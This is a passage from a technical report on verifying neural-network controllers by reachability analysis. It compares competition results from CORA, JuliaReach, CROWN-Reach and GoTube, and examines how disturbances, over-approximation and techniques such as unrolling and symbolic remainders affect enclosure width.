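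JuliaReach also models w as an unknown constant, which may make its problem easier than the one the other tools solved. Its proof does not cover disturbances that vary over time, which can have a larger effect than constant ones when there is feedback, as in the rotating example. The largest effect is the same for both kinds in a system without feedback, because the worst disturbance there always pushes in one direction. CORA uses the method by Kochdumper and colleagues, which allows the disturbance to change at every instant.

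JuliaReach split the starting set into 21 boxes, using three ranges for x₁ and seven for the heading, to get a tight enough enclosure. It did not split the speed, the only coordinate the disturbance acts on directly. This suggests that uncertainty in the starting state, especially in the heading, was a bigger obstacle to a tight enclosure than the disturbance.

### The pilot's choice in VerticalCAS

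The VerticalCAS system advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its networks issue an advisory every second, and the pilot picks one of up to three accelerations that the advisory permits. After an advisory to climb, for example, the pilot may accelerate upward at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is 32.2 feet per second squared. The aircraft must be more than 100 feet apart in altitude at each of ten steps, whichever accelerations the pilot picks.

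The pilot's choice acts as a disturbance because it can take any value from a known set at each step. The set is unusual only because it has a few discrete values and depends on the advisory. With three options at each of ten steps, there are up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences.

The rules let tools avoid these sequences by fixing in advance how the acceleration is chosen. One version always takes the middle acceleration, and the other takes whichever acceleration brings the aircraft closer together at that step. CORA and CROWN-Reach ran both versions, and JuliaReach ran only the middle one. All three analysed the four possible starting climb rates separately.

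Fixing the pilot's choice of acceleration keeps the range of altitudes from growing. The starting altitudes span 4 feet, and the climb rate is a single number. As long as the network gives the same advisory for the whole range, which CROWN-Reach checks at every step, every state receives the same acceleration. The range then moves up or down but is still 4 feet wide after ten steps. If the pilot could choose freely between g/4 and g/3, the range would be about 38 feet wide after five steps. Different parts of it might then receive different advisories, so the program would have to follow several branches.

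The choice of acceleration can also determine whether the loop is safe. When the pilot's aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach verify the requirement with the middle acceleration and falsify it with the worst one. The benchmark's equations reproduce all eight verdicts if we assume that the network advises climbing at every step. Under that assumption, for the starting altitude nearest to the other aircraft, the smallest gap is 103 feet with the middle acceleration, but the gap falls to 98 feet at the third step with the worst one. The two accelerations differ by only g/24, or about 1.3 feet per second squared.

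A modest disturbance pushes this loop out of the safe region within three steps. The violation is real, because an actual run leaves the region.

By the same reasoning, the original requirement fails for three of the four starting climb rates. It lets the pilot choose the acceleration freely, and each of these rates has a violating run under the worst choice. For the fourth, a descent at 19.5 feet per second, both fixed versions are safe. This does not prove that every sequence of accelerations is safe, because the acceleration that looks worst at one step may lead the network to issue a stronger advisory at the next.

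### Docking: an exploding set and a tight speed limit

In the Docking benchmark, a spacecraft moves near another one for 40 seconds. The plant is linear, and a network with two layers of 256 neurons controls the thrust. The spacecraft has to obey a speed limit that depends on its distance from the other craft:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 2n · distance, with n = 0.001027.

No tool has proved this for the full starting set, and CORA's reachable set explodes while its simulations look stable. In their general discussion, Sasaki and colleagues explain the failure differently. They call the plant and controller relatively simple and attribute the failure to the nonlinear speed limit, the only requirement of its kind in the competition.

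A loose relaxation of the network is a more likely cause of CORA's explosion than the speed limit, because the starting set is large. It covers 36 units in each position coordinate and 0.56 in each velocity. The speed limit cannot explain the explosion, because the plant and the network determine the reachable set and the program uses the limit only to check that set.

But the speed limit makes a proof harder. Among the starting states, the highest speed is 0.396 and the shortest distance is 99. At that distance the limit is 0.403, so the margin is less than 2% of the speed. Unless the network slows the spacecraft quickly, a very small overestimate of the velocities would make the proof fail.

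JuliaReach's result fits this explanation. JuliaReach could not prove the requirement for the full set, but it succeeded with the full range of positions when the starting velocities ranged from −0.14 to 0.14 instead of −0.28 to 0.28. Halving the velocity range raises the smallest margin from 0.007 to about 0.2, but it also gives the program a smaller set to relax, so the result does not show whether the larger margin or the smaller set mattered more.

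GoTube, a statistical tool in the 2024 round, does not carry over-approximation errors from one step to the next, but its results hold only with a chosen level of confidence, here 90% (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024, *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*). It computed a reachable set at every step for the full range of starting states, but could verify the speed limit only after the radius of the starting set was halved. The limit was therefore hard to verify even for a method that avoids accumulated errors.

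### CartPole and its 500 control steps

In CartPole, a network balances a pole on a moving cart and updates the control input every 0.02 seconds. The cart's position and the pole's angle each start within 0.1 of zero. Between 8 and 10 seconds, the position, angle and angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero. The 10-second run has 500 control steps, while every other benchmark has at most 50.

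CORA verified the requirement only after reducing every starting radius to 40% of its original value, which in four dimensions leaves 2.6% of the original volume. Even so, the proof took 227 seconds. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" for the benchmark, and immrax and JuliaReach list no result for it. GoTube verified the full starting set in 40 seconds in 2024, again with 90% confidence.

Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high control frequency makes the computations more conservative. The benchmark leaves little room for overestimation. To get from a radius of 0.1 to 0.001 in the 400 steps before the 8-second mark, an enclosure has to shrink by at least 1.1% per step on average. If the true reachable set shrinks by 2% per step, the computation can add no more than about 0.9% to the radius at each step. An excess of this size would compound to only 19% over 20 steps, which would hardly matter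 in the pendulum problems, but over 400 steps it multiplies the radius by 32.

GoTube's success suggests that the loop meets the requirement and that the other tools fail because overapproximation accumulates in their reachable sets. GoTube's result holds with 90% confidence, so it is good evidence but not a proof.

### The quadrotor and the cost of a loose enclosure

The quadrotor benchmark has 12 states. The three positions and three velocities start between −0.4 and 0.4, and the other six states start at zero. The network has to bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 and keep it there, with a time horizon of 5 seconds.

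CORA verified this requirement for the full starting set in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach did too, but it had to divide the set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only when the six uncertain states started within 0.004 of zero, a hundredth of the original radius. Since the other two tools proved that the loop meets the requirement from the full set, JuliaReach must have failed there because its enclosure of the reachable states was too loose.

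Splitting the starting set cannot easily make up for such a difference. Covering it with boxes of radius 0.004 would take 100 boxes along each of six dimensions, or 10¹² in total. At about 10 seconds per box, the analysis would take more than 300,000 years on a single processor. Some dimensions might not need such fine splitting. CROWN-Reach, for example, did not split two of the velocities at all.

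How much splitting a problem requires depends heavily on the tool. In the following table, 1 means that Sasaki and colleagues mention no splitting.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Single pendulum | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 1 | 12 | 240 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown | 225 | 72 |
| Quadrotor | 1 | 1,024 | unknown |

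CORA analysed the quadrotor without splitting the initial set but failed on the double pendulum, which has a third as many states. JuliaReach did the reverse. Unicycle, the only problem in the table that includes a disturbance, required less splitting than most of the others.

The TORA results also show why it is hard to isolate a single cause by comparing benchmarks. JuliaReach split the starting set into 240 boxes for the ReLU controller but did not have to split it for the sigmoid controller or for the one that combines ReLU with the hyperbolic tangent. The ReLU problem also has a larger starting set and twice as many control steps, so the activation function may not be the main reason for the difference.

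### Earlier rounds

The competition began in 2019 with five benchmarks and three tools, which verified fewer than two benchmarks each on average. By 2024 it had 12 benchmarks, which the 2025 and 2026 rounds reused. The Unicycle disturbance has been 0.0001 since at least 2024, so the latest rounds can't be used to compare disturbance bounds.

One tool, NNV, failed on Unicycle, returning "unknown" in both 2024 and 2025. It did not take part in 2026. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists five tools for the 2025 round. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute all of NNV's unknown results to its conservative approach.

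This failure is weak evidence about the effect of disturbances, because in 2024 NNV also returned "unknown" for seven problems without disturbances: both double pendulum controllers, CartPole, Docking, the quadrotor, attitude control and one of the Navigation controllers. The results table lists a computing time of zero for these seven and for Unicycle, so the entries may not come from completed runs. In the same round, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the Unicycle requirement, and GoTube verified it with 90% confidence.

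Few verdicts have changed since then. In 2025, the only new proof from a returning tool was CORA's for a Navigation controller, and it required splitting the starting set. The verdicts stayed essentially the same in 2026.

The computing times changed more. JuliaReach took 37 seconds for Unicycle in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 7 in 2026. Its proof for the double pendulum took 25 minutes, then 40, then 14. Sasaki and colleagues credit the latest improvement to a major revision of the software libraries for Taylor models. CORA's time for the quadrotor fell from 215 seconds in 2024 to about 30 in 2025. Faster programs can analyse more pieces in the same time, which may help with problems such as the double pendulum. However, these gains do not show how a larger disturbance affects the enclosures.

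### Evidence about disturbances

The benchmark results show that enclosures can fail without any disturbance, especially with large starting sets and long horizons. The only continuous disturbance in the suite is tiny, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each found a proof despite it. In VerticalCAS, the pilot's choice quickly leads to a violation, but the violation is real rather than an effect of over-approximation. The suite therefore does not support the claim that modest disturbances push enclosures out of the safe region within a few steps.

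The benchmark results do not refute the claim either, because no tool ran the same loop with several disturbance bounds. An "unknown" verdict also does not show at which step the enclosure left the safe region, so the results provide no general measure of how quickly proofs fail.

The successful proofs may also make the tools look more robust than they would be on a new problem. CORA's developers tuned its parameters for every benchmark, and JuliaReach uses different error tolerances and splits for different problems. In 2024, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues noted that many tools need such manual tuning and proposed a future comparison that would use unseen benchmarks and allow no manual tuning. A user with a new loop and a larger disturbance would have to find suitable settings first.

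Unicycle would be a good benchmark to start a proper test with, since its existing proofs take only seconds. One could analyse it with no disturbance and with bounds of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.004, keeping all other settings the same. Without feedback, a bound of 0.001 would shift the position by up to 0.05, as much as the uncertain starting speed does, and a bound of 0.004 would shift it by up to 0.2, the half-width of the goal set in x₂. JuliaReach would also have to let the disturbance vary over time.

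Docking and CartPole are less suitable for this test because the proofs for their full starting sets already fail at a disturbance bound of zero. For any loop, the test would also need an estimate of the true reachable set at each disturbance bound. Without it, a failed proof could also mean that the disturbance had really pushed the system away from its goal.

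## Measuring how much of the growth is real

When a proof fails, the enclosure alone does not show whether the loop's states really spread that far. Computing an inner estimate as well can help, because the true reachable set lies between the two.

### Following two widths

In the rotating loop from the earlier sections, computing the inner estimate takes only one simulated run for each axis and step. The run starts at the worst corner of the starting square and receives the worst disturbance throughout, so it ends at the edge of the true set. With a disturbance bound of 0.01, the radii per axis are as follows.

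| Step | Inner estimate | Enclosure, boxed at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| 2 | 0.104 | 0.185 |
| 3 | 0.134 | 0.245 |
| 5 | 0.131 | 0.420 |
| 10 | 0.113 | 1.49 |
| 20 | 0.117 | 17.0 |

Both radii grow at the first step, and this growth is real. After that, only the enclosure keeps growing.

If the inner radius and the enclosure's radius both grow, the true set has probably grown too, but not certainly. For example, if the inner radius rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the enclosure's radius rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the true radius could have stayed at 0.25. Growth is certain only if the later inner radius exceeds the enclosure's earlier radius. The enclosure is usually exact at step 0, so any later inner radius larger than the starting radius proves growth.

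If only the enclosure grows, either the computation is adding the growth or the inner estimate is missing it. A better inner estimate may settle the matter, and so may a separate proof that the true set stays small. *React to Surprises* (2025), which concerns neural controllers designed to keep a loop stable, contains a suitable lemma for contracting loops. In such a loop, the distance between two undisturbed runs after t steps is at most β·α^t times their initial distance, with α below 1. If the disturbance never exceeds d̄, every disturbed run eventually comes within about

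β·d̄/(1 − α)

of an undisturbed one. With α = 0.9, β = 2 and d̄ = 0.01, this distance is 0.2. An enclosure that goes on growing far beyond it must contain excess. However, someone first has to prove that the loop is contracting, which may be difficult for a network whose training did not aim at this.

### The farthest state in each direction

For nonlinear loops, the worst disturbance is harder to find. Lew and colleagues give a method for systems of the form

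dx/dt = f(t, x) + g(t, x)·w, with w(t) in W at every instant.

It computes the convex hull of the reachable set, the smallest convex set that contains it. The hull is as wide as the reachable set in every direction, so it is enough for measuring widths.

To find the width in a direction d, one needs the disturbance that pushes the final state farthest in that direction. The Pontryagin maximum principle, a standard result in optimal control, describes this disturbance with a second vector p(t). This vector gives the direction in which a small push at time t would move the final state farthest towards d. The worst disturbance at time t is therefore the point of W that lies farthest in the direction g(t, x)ᵀp(t). The vector p follows its own equation,

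dp/dt = −(∇f + ∇g·w)ᵀ p.

This is difficult because x is known at the start but p only at the end, where it equals d. A program would have to search for a matching pair separately for each direction, and it could return a run that is only locally the worst.

Lew and colleagues avoid the search by choosing p at the start instead and computing x and p forward together. They don't know in advance for which final direction a run will be the worst case, but they need all directions anyway. They prove that if p(0) takes every direction, the convex hull of the resulting end states is exactly the convex hull of the reachable set. They can therefore search over the points of a sphere, or of a circle if there are two states, instead of all possible disturbance histories.

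With a single state variable, there are only two directions, so two runs give the exact reachable interval. One starts at the upper end of the starting interval and always receives the largest disturbance, and the other starts at the lower end and always receives the smallest. In a loop that rotates the state, p rotates too, so the worst disturbance rotates with the state.

In practice, the program picks a finite number of directions and takes the convex hull of the end states. Each of these runs could really happen, so apart from numerical integration errors the result lies inside the true hull. If no direction is farther than δ from one of the chosen ones, the distance between the computed hull and the true one is at most

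½·(L + H)·δ².

Here L limits how fast the end state changes with the initial direction, and H limits how fast that rate varies. For a system with two states, using ten times as many directions reduces this bound by a factor of 100.

Enlarging the computed hull by this amount produces an enclosure if L and H are true upper bounds. In a spacecraft experiment, Lew and colleagues estimated L and H from 100,000 samples, which may miss the largest values.

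The method also needs a number of directions that grows exponentially with the number of states. The dynamics have to be smooth, which excludes ReLU networks, and the basic version requires W to have a smooth, curved boundary. If W is a box, the program replaces it with one rounded shape just inside it and another just outside, which gives an inner and an outer hull. If the disturbance acts on only some of the states, the program adds small artificial disturbances to the others, so the result contains the true hull and no longer serves as an inner estimate.

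### The method on a neural feedback loop

Lew and colleagues tested the method on a neural feedback loop that Everett and colleagues had used. Its plant has a position and a velocity, like the cart in the earlier example. Lew's team replaced the network's ReLU neurons with softplus neurons, a smooth version of ReLU, and analysed 4 seconds in steps of 0.25 seconds.

The starting set was an ellipse centered at position 2.75 and velocity 0, with half-widths of 0.35 and 0.14. The disturbance could take any value in a disc of radius 0.071. For comparison, Lew and colleagues ran Reach-LP, a tool by Everett and colleagues that bounds the network with linear functions. Reach-LP only handles disturbance sets with flat sides, so its runs used boxes for both the disturbances and the starting states. These boxes fit inside the disc and the ellipse and cover 64% of their areas.

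Reach-LP therefore had to enclose fewer starting states and weaker disturbances. Its sets were still far larger than the true ones and did not reflect the loop's stability. Since its inputs were smaller, the excess must come from the computation. The comparison does not separate the excess caused by relaxing the network from that caused by the shapes Reach-LP uses for its sets. Lew and colleagues point out that other tools may be more accurate on such problems, though they may need more computation.

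The hull method's estimates were orders of magnitude more accurate than those from random simulation with the same number of runs. Lew and colleagues plot these errors but don't give numerical values. They used the hull method itself, with 10,000 directions, as the reference for the true set, so the comparison relies on their theorem. They also simulated 100,000 random disturbances at each time step, and every resulting run stayed inside a hull computed from 1,000 directions. This is a weak test, because random runs rarely come near the edge of the reachable set.

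### Why random simulation understates the true set

A simple loop shows how far random runs stay from the edge of the reachable set. Let x(k+1) = x(k) + w(k), with x(0) = 0 and each disturbance w(k) between −0.01 and 0.01. The largest possible deviation after k steps is 0.01·k, which occurs only if every disturbance is 0.01 or every one is −0.01. If a simulation draws each disturbance at random from this interval, they mostly cancel. The next table gives the typical largest deviation among 100,000 such runs.

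| Steps | True radius | Largest deviation in 100,000 random runs | Share of the true radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.074 | 74% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 36% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 26% |
| 500 | 5.00 | 0.58 | 12% |

More runs hardly help. With 10 million runs, the largest deviation after 50 steps would typically be 0.21 instead of 0.18.

The true radius grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the simulated radius grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Even an exact enclosure would therefore seem to get looser as the horizon grows when compared with simulations. After 500 steps, it would be almost nine times as wide as the simulated runs, even though it contained only reachable states. Treating the whole gap between simulation and enclosure as computational error overstates that error.

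Shorter time steps make the problem worse. If a simulation covers the same period but draws a new disturbance ten times as often, the disturbances cancel more and the simulated spread shrinks, although the true set stays the same. Lew and colleagues make this point about continuous-time disturbances. In their method, the number of directions depends only on the number of states.

Random simulation works better when the starting state is the only unknown. In a loop with two state variables, each run then depends on two unknown numbers, and a few thousand runs cover the possibilities well. Everett and colleagues used such simulations to measure the error of several methods on a loop without noise. They divided the area of each computed set by the area of the smallest box around the simulated states and subtracted 1. With disturbances, that box would be too small and the calculated error too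 large.

### RINO's inner and outer sets

The tool RINO computes inner estimates and enclosures together for loops whose networks have differentiable activation functions. Goubault and Putot (2022) report that on a set of standard benchmarks it was about as precise as Verisig 2.0, more precise than ReachNN*, and at least ten times as fast as both. Neither of those tools computes inner estimates.

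RINO bounds the derivatives of the final state with respect to the unknown inputs. Suppose an input lies between −1 and 1, the final state is 0 when the input is 0, and the derivative always lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The final state is at least 0.4 for the input 1 and at most −0.4 for the input −1. Since it changes continuously with the input, it takes every value in between, so [−0.4, 0.4] is an inner estimate. The derivative never exceeds 0.6, so [−0.6, 0.6] is an enclosure.

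If the program can only bound the derivative between −0.1 and 0.6, the inner estimate shrinks to the single value 0. Larger sets usually produce looser bounds on the derivatives, which both widen the enclosure and shrink the inner estimate. An inner estimate that vanishes after many steps is therefore weak evidence about the size of the true set.

SLEBoK's *RINO*, an entry in a catalogue of verification tools, lists inner estimates for each coordinate and for two or three coordinates jointly among the tool's outputs. The single-coordinate estimates are enough to measure widths, but together they do not form a box of reachable states, because the loop may be unable to reach the extremes of two coordinates at once.

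The entry also lists ranges that are reachable robustly with respect to disturbances. In *Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems*, Goubault and Putot connect this notion with earlier definitions of reachable sets. A value is in the robust range if, for every allowed disturbance, some choice of the other inputs reaches it. Take z = x + w, with x between −1 and 1 and w between −0.3 and 0.3. The full range of z is −1.3 to 1.3, but the robust range is only −0.7 to 0.7. If the disturbance bound doubles to 0.6, the full range grows to ±1.6 and the robust range shrinks to ±0.4. Both ranges are exact, so none of the widening gap between them is computational error. Measuring real growth therefore requires the inner estimate of the full range rather than the robust range.

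### Experiments with disturbances

A search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that vary the disturbance bound on a fixed neural feedback loop. Some recent methods do not yet handle disturbances. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025), for example, leaves them to future work.

*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) already included process and measurement noise in its method. The longer article from later that year contains the closest experiment, which applies Reach-LP to a quadrotor with six states (three positions and three velocities) and a network with two layers of 32 neurons. Everett and colleagues analysed it once without noise and once with process noise of up to 0.005 and measurement noise of up to 0.001 in each state.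 Computing the sets over a horizon of 12 steps (1.2 seconds) took 0.11 seconds in each case. Everett and colleagues describe the bounds as meaningful over this horizon.

The real effect of the process noise should be small. The noise adds to the rate of change of each state, so without feedback it could shift a velocity by at most 0.006 and a position by about 0.01 in 1.2 seconds. The network's reaction, which also depends on the measurement noise, could change these figures.

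The experiment does not show how the width depends on either kind of noise, because it uses only one noise level and applies both kinds together. It also compares the boxes with random samples instead of an inner estimate. The following table compares it with the other experiments in this report that come closest to showing this dependence.

| Experiment | Disturbance bounds | Steps | Published result |
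|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues, position and velocity | 0 | 5 | errors relative to samples |
| Everett and colleagues, quadrotor | 0 and 0.005 | 12 | plots of the sets |
| Lew and colleagues, position and velocity | 0.071 | 16 | plots of sets and errors |
| Unicycle in ARCH-COMP | 0.0001 | 50 | verdicts and computing times |

For the rotating loop, one can calculate how both radii change with the disturbance bound.

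| Step | Disturbance bound | True radius | Enclosure, boxed at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.162 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.104 | 0.185 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.126 | 0.207 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.053 | 0.425 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.544 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.165 | 0.664 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.035 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.113 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.191 | 1.86 |

At step 10, raising the disturbance bound from 0 to 0.02 makes the true set more than five times as wide but the enclosure only 1.7 times as wide. The enclosure still grows more in absolute terms, since its radius increases by 0.74 and the true radius by 0.16. Without the column for the true radius, a reader could underestimate the disturbance's relative effect or overestimate its absolute effect.

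### Four checks on a loose enclosure

When a proof fails, an engineer can usually rerun the analysis with one change at a time. Four changes are particularly informative: setting the disturbance to zero, raising the order limit, splitting the starting set more finely and computing an inner estimate. For the rotating loop at step 10, with a disturbance bound of 0.01, these changes give the following results.

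| Calculation | Radius | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Original enclosure | 1.49 | |
| Zero disturbance | 1.12 | growth that needs no disturbance |
| Order limit of 11, so no reduction | 0.113 | excess from order reduction |
| Starting square split into 4 | 0.95 | excess that depends on the size of the starting set |
| Starting square split ever more finely | approaches 0.41 | the same |
| Inner estimate | 0.113 | real spread |

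If the proof still fails with the disturbance set to zero, as it does for Docking, reducing the disturbance will not make it succeed. If the proof succeeds, the disturbance contributed to the original failure, but it may have done so by pushing the real states out of the safe region or only by enlarging the computational errors. For a loop with measurement noise, it is worth setting each kind of noise to zero separately.

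Raising the order limit changes neither the loop nor the disturbance, so any width this removes was excess. If the width barely changes, the enclosure may still be loose for other reasons, such as the conversion between set forms. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems* (2021) describes how programs that combine different methods for the plant and the network lose dependencies between variables in every control cycle, until the accumulated error makes the result useless. Storing more generators does not restore those dependencies.

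Splitting the starting set more finely also leaves the true set unchanged, but it reduces errors that grow with the size of the set, such as those from relaxing the network. In the experiment without noise, Everett and colleagues split the starting set into 16 parts and reduced Reach-LP's error from 1,590 to 34. This means the computed set's area fell from about 1,600 times that of the box around the samples to 35 times. Computing time rose from 0.017 to 0.26 seconds.

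But splitting divides only the starting set. Every piece still receives the full disturbance at each step, so the radius in the table never falls below 0.41, which is 3.6 times the true value. Over a long horizon in a stable loop, the starting set has little effect on the reachable set, so splitting it further helps little.

The decreases from separate checks do not add up to the total excess, because the checks partly remove the same error. In the table, removing the order reduction lowers the radius by 1.38, which is the entire excess, and splitting alone lowers it by up to 1.08. In a neural loop the overlap can be larger, because a smaller set at one step also reduces the relaxation error at the next.

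If raising the order limit or using a finer split narrows the enclosure, some of the original width was excess. The remaining width may also include excess, because the enclosure may be loose for a reason that neither change affects. Only the inner estimate gives direct evidence of real spread.

### Why subtraction gives the wrong answer

Subtracting the zero-disturbance width from the full width overstates the real effect of the disturbance. Boxing enlarges the part of the set that comes from the disturbance as well as the rest, and the difference includes that enlargement. In the rotating loop at step 10, the difference is 1.49 − 1.12 = 0.37, almost five times the disturbance's real contribution of 0.078.

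The calculation for the rotating loop is linear, so the starting set and the disturbance contribute separately. They no longer do if the error grows with the square of the radius. Suppose the starting uncertainty contributes 0.2 to the radius, the disturbance contributes 0.1, and the error equals the radius squared. The error is then 0.09, of which 0.04 comes from the starting uncertainty alone, 0.01 from the disturbance alone, and 0.04 from the interaction between them.

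| Included in the calculation | Radius before the error | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting set only | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Disturbance only | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.09 |

The separate errors add up to 0.05, but the combined error is 0.09. The remaining 0.04 arises only when both are present. Subtracting the zero-disturbance result therefore attributes 0.39 − 0.24 = 0.15 to the disturbance, 50% more than its real contribution of 0.1. Such an interaction can determine whether the computed set stays bounded when the single-radius model is close to its threshold. Fang and colleagues account for these interactions by defining the error as a function of the state, the control input and the disturbance together.

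A comparison method in the spacecraft experiment by Lew and colleagues is an extreme case. It linearises the dynamics and encloses the angular velocities in an ellipsoid, starting from a single known state. At each step it adds a ball of radius

√3·(w̄ + ½·H·r²),

where w̄ is the disturbance bound, r is the ellipsoid's largest radius and H limits how fast the slope of the dynamics changes. Without disturbance, r starts at zero and stays there, so the computed set is a single point. Subtraction would therefore attribute the entire width of the disturbed set to the disturbance. Yet Lew and colleagues found these sets much larger than their own estimates, so large that a controller relying on them would have rejected a valid plan. Both the factor √3 and the error term add excess that appears only when there is a disturbance.

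Subtraction can also underestimate the growth. Suppose an actuator limits a quantity to the range from −1 to 1. Before the limit applies, the quantity's true radius is 0.3 without disturbance and 0.5 with it, but a loose enclosure has radii of 1.2 and 1.5. The limit cuts both enclosures to a radius of 1, so their difference is zero, although the disturbance adds 0.2 to the true radius.

A more reliable method compares two inner estimates, one with the disturbance and one without. If each estimate falls short of its true radius by at most ε, the difference between them is within ε of the disturbance's real contribution. The error bound by Lew and colleagues can provide ε for the disturbed loop. Their theorem does not cover the undisturbed loop, whose disturbance set is a single point. But only the starting state is unknown in that loop, so if it has few state variables, one can sample the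 starting set densely instead.

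## Slowing the growth over long horizons

If the checks show that much of an enclosure's width is excess, an engineer can change the computation. Most remedies remove only one source of excess and need more time or memory. They cannot shrink the true reachable set, though retraining the network can if the engineer is still free to change it.

### Bounding several steps at once

A step-by-step analysis computes E(1) from the initial set, simplifies it, computes E(2) from E(1), and so on. An unrolled analysis joins several copies of the loop into one calculation. For example, it bounds x(5) directly in terms of the starting state and the five disturbances, without replacing the intermediate states with boxes. Researchers often call the first method concrete and the second symbolic.

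Unrolling reduces the wrapping effect because the program simplifies the set less often. Suppose a program computes the rotating loop exactly over jumps of several steps and encloses the set in a box only at the end of each jump. With a disturbance bound of 0.01, the radii along each axis are as follows.

| Steps per jump | Radius at step 15 | Radius at step 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.06 | about 264,000 |
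| 3 | 0.280 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.179 | 0.267 |
| No boxing | 0.124 | 0.120 |

Each box enlarges the set by a factor of up to √2, however long the jump, while the loop shrinks the set by a tenth at every step. For a three-step jump, the combined factor is 0.9³·√2, or 1.03, so the radius still grows. For a five-step jump it is 0.84, and the radius settles at 0.289. Even jumps do better, as in the earlier two-step example. Every stable linear loop has a jump length beyond which the boxes stay bounded, but a loop that settles slowly needs long jumps. If the rotating loop shrank the set by only 1% per step, an odd jump would have to cover at least 35 steps to keep the boxes bounded.

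Long jumps require a lot of computation. Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, compute them with mixed-integer programs, in which yes-or-no variables record which neurons are on. If one step needs m such variables, n steps need n·m, and in the worst case the solver has to try about 2^(nm) combinations. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) also names scalability as the main difficulty of unrolled analysis, and partly addresses it by tracking which variables depend on which.

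Sidrane and Tumova's program chooses the jump length to fit a time budget. It unrolls from the initial set over one step, then two, then three, until it estimates that a longer jump would exceed the budget. It then covers the rest of the horizon in jumps of the length it has reached. This makes the early sets the most accurate, which matters because early errors have the most time to compound. On a pendulum, a cart with a rotating weight and two car controllers, the program reached about the same error as a hand-tuned mixture of long and short jumps in 20 to 70% less time. A larger budget usually reduced the error.

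*Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober and How, 2024) presents CARV, a method that uses the safety requirement to choose where to unroll. CARV computes step-by-step boxes, which take little compute, until one touches an unsafe region. It then recomputes that box with a longer jump from an earlier set, up to a maximum jump length. If the new box still touches the unsafe region, CARV recomputes a whole chain of long jumps from the initial set. It does not tighten boxes that touch no unsafe region.

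Rober and How compared four methods on a plant with a position and a velocity over 30 steps, and on a robot that steers around two obstacles over 52 steps.

| Method | Position and velocity | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the initial set | 20.8 s | 540 s |
| Unrolling from the start | 29.4 s | out of memory |
| Fixed mixture of jumps | no proof (1.8 s) | no proof (9.7 s) |
| CARV | 3.1 s | 9.3 s |

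The robot's network has only 70 neurons, but 52 copies of it contain 3,640. Splitting needed 648 pieces and used all 32 gigabytes of the computer's memory. The fixed mixture took about as long as CARV on the robot, so CARV's advantage there came from choosing better which sets to refine.

CARV would save less on a requirement such as CartPole's, which is tight at every step of the last two seconds. Unrolling also doesn't remove the relaxation errors, because the program still has to relax every copy of the network.

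None of these experiments includes a disturbance, which would add new unknown inputs at every step of a jump. A disturbance that acts separately on four states would add 200 inputs over 50 steps. It would also widen the ranges over which the later copies of the network have to be relaxed.

### Symbolic remainders

The wrapping effect can occur within a single control step in Taylor-model tools. The polynomial part of a Taylor model tracks how variables depend on each other, but the tools normally handle the remainder with interval arithmetic. Each network layer applies a linear map, and interval arithmetic puts a new box around the remainder each time.

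Wang and colleagues describe a program that avoids this by storing the remainder symbolically, as its original interval and a matrix. The program multiplies the matrix by each new linear map and computes a box only at the end. Suppose a remainder of ±0.01 in two coordinates passes through eight maps that each rotate it by 45 degrees. Interval arithmetic multiplies its radius by √2 each time, so the radius grows to 0.16. The product of the eight matrices is a full turn, so the symbolic remainder still has a radius of 0.01.

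*POLAR* (2021) adapted symbolic remainders, a method from work on differential equations, to the layers of a neural network. It reports significant improvements over earlier tools. Some of the improvement may come from its new approximation of activation functions, so the comparison does not measure the gain from symbolic remainders alone.

Deeper networks require more computation, because each layer has to update the remainders of all earlier layers. In Wang and colleagues' algorithm, these updates take 16 additional loop passes for five layers and about 2,400 for 50. The controllers in ARCH-COMP have at most five hidden layers, so the added computation there should be small.

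The algorithm converts the remainder to an interval at the network's output, so wrapping can occur again between control steps. A program could carry the matrices across steps, but then the disturbance would add a new matrix and interval at each step, which in a linear loop amounts to keeping every generator.

Another approach, shrink wrapping, replaces a Taylor model whose remainder has grown large with a new one that contains it and has a smaller remainder. For example, 0.1·a ± 0.01, with a between −1 and 1, becomes 0.11·a. Later steps can then treat the whole range as part of the polynomial. However, a no longer identifies the starting state exactly, and with several variables the new set is usually somewhat larger than the old one. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) combines shrink wrapping with symbolic remainders for controllers that compute their inputs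 by gradient descent, which involves very long calculations.

### Splitting and its limit

Splitting the set reduces the errors that grow with its size. Everett and colleagues combined splitting with linear bounds and computed sets five times tighter than those from Reach-SDP, an earlier method without splitting, in 1/150 of the time.

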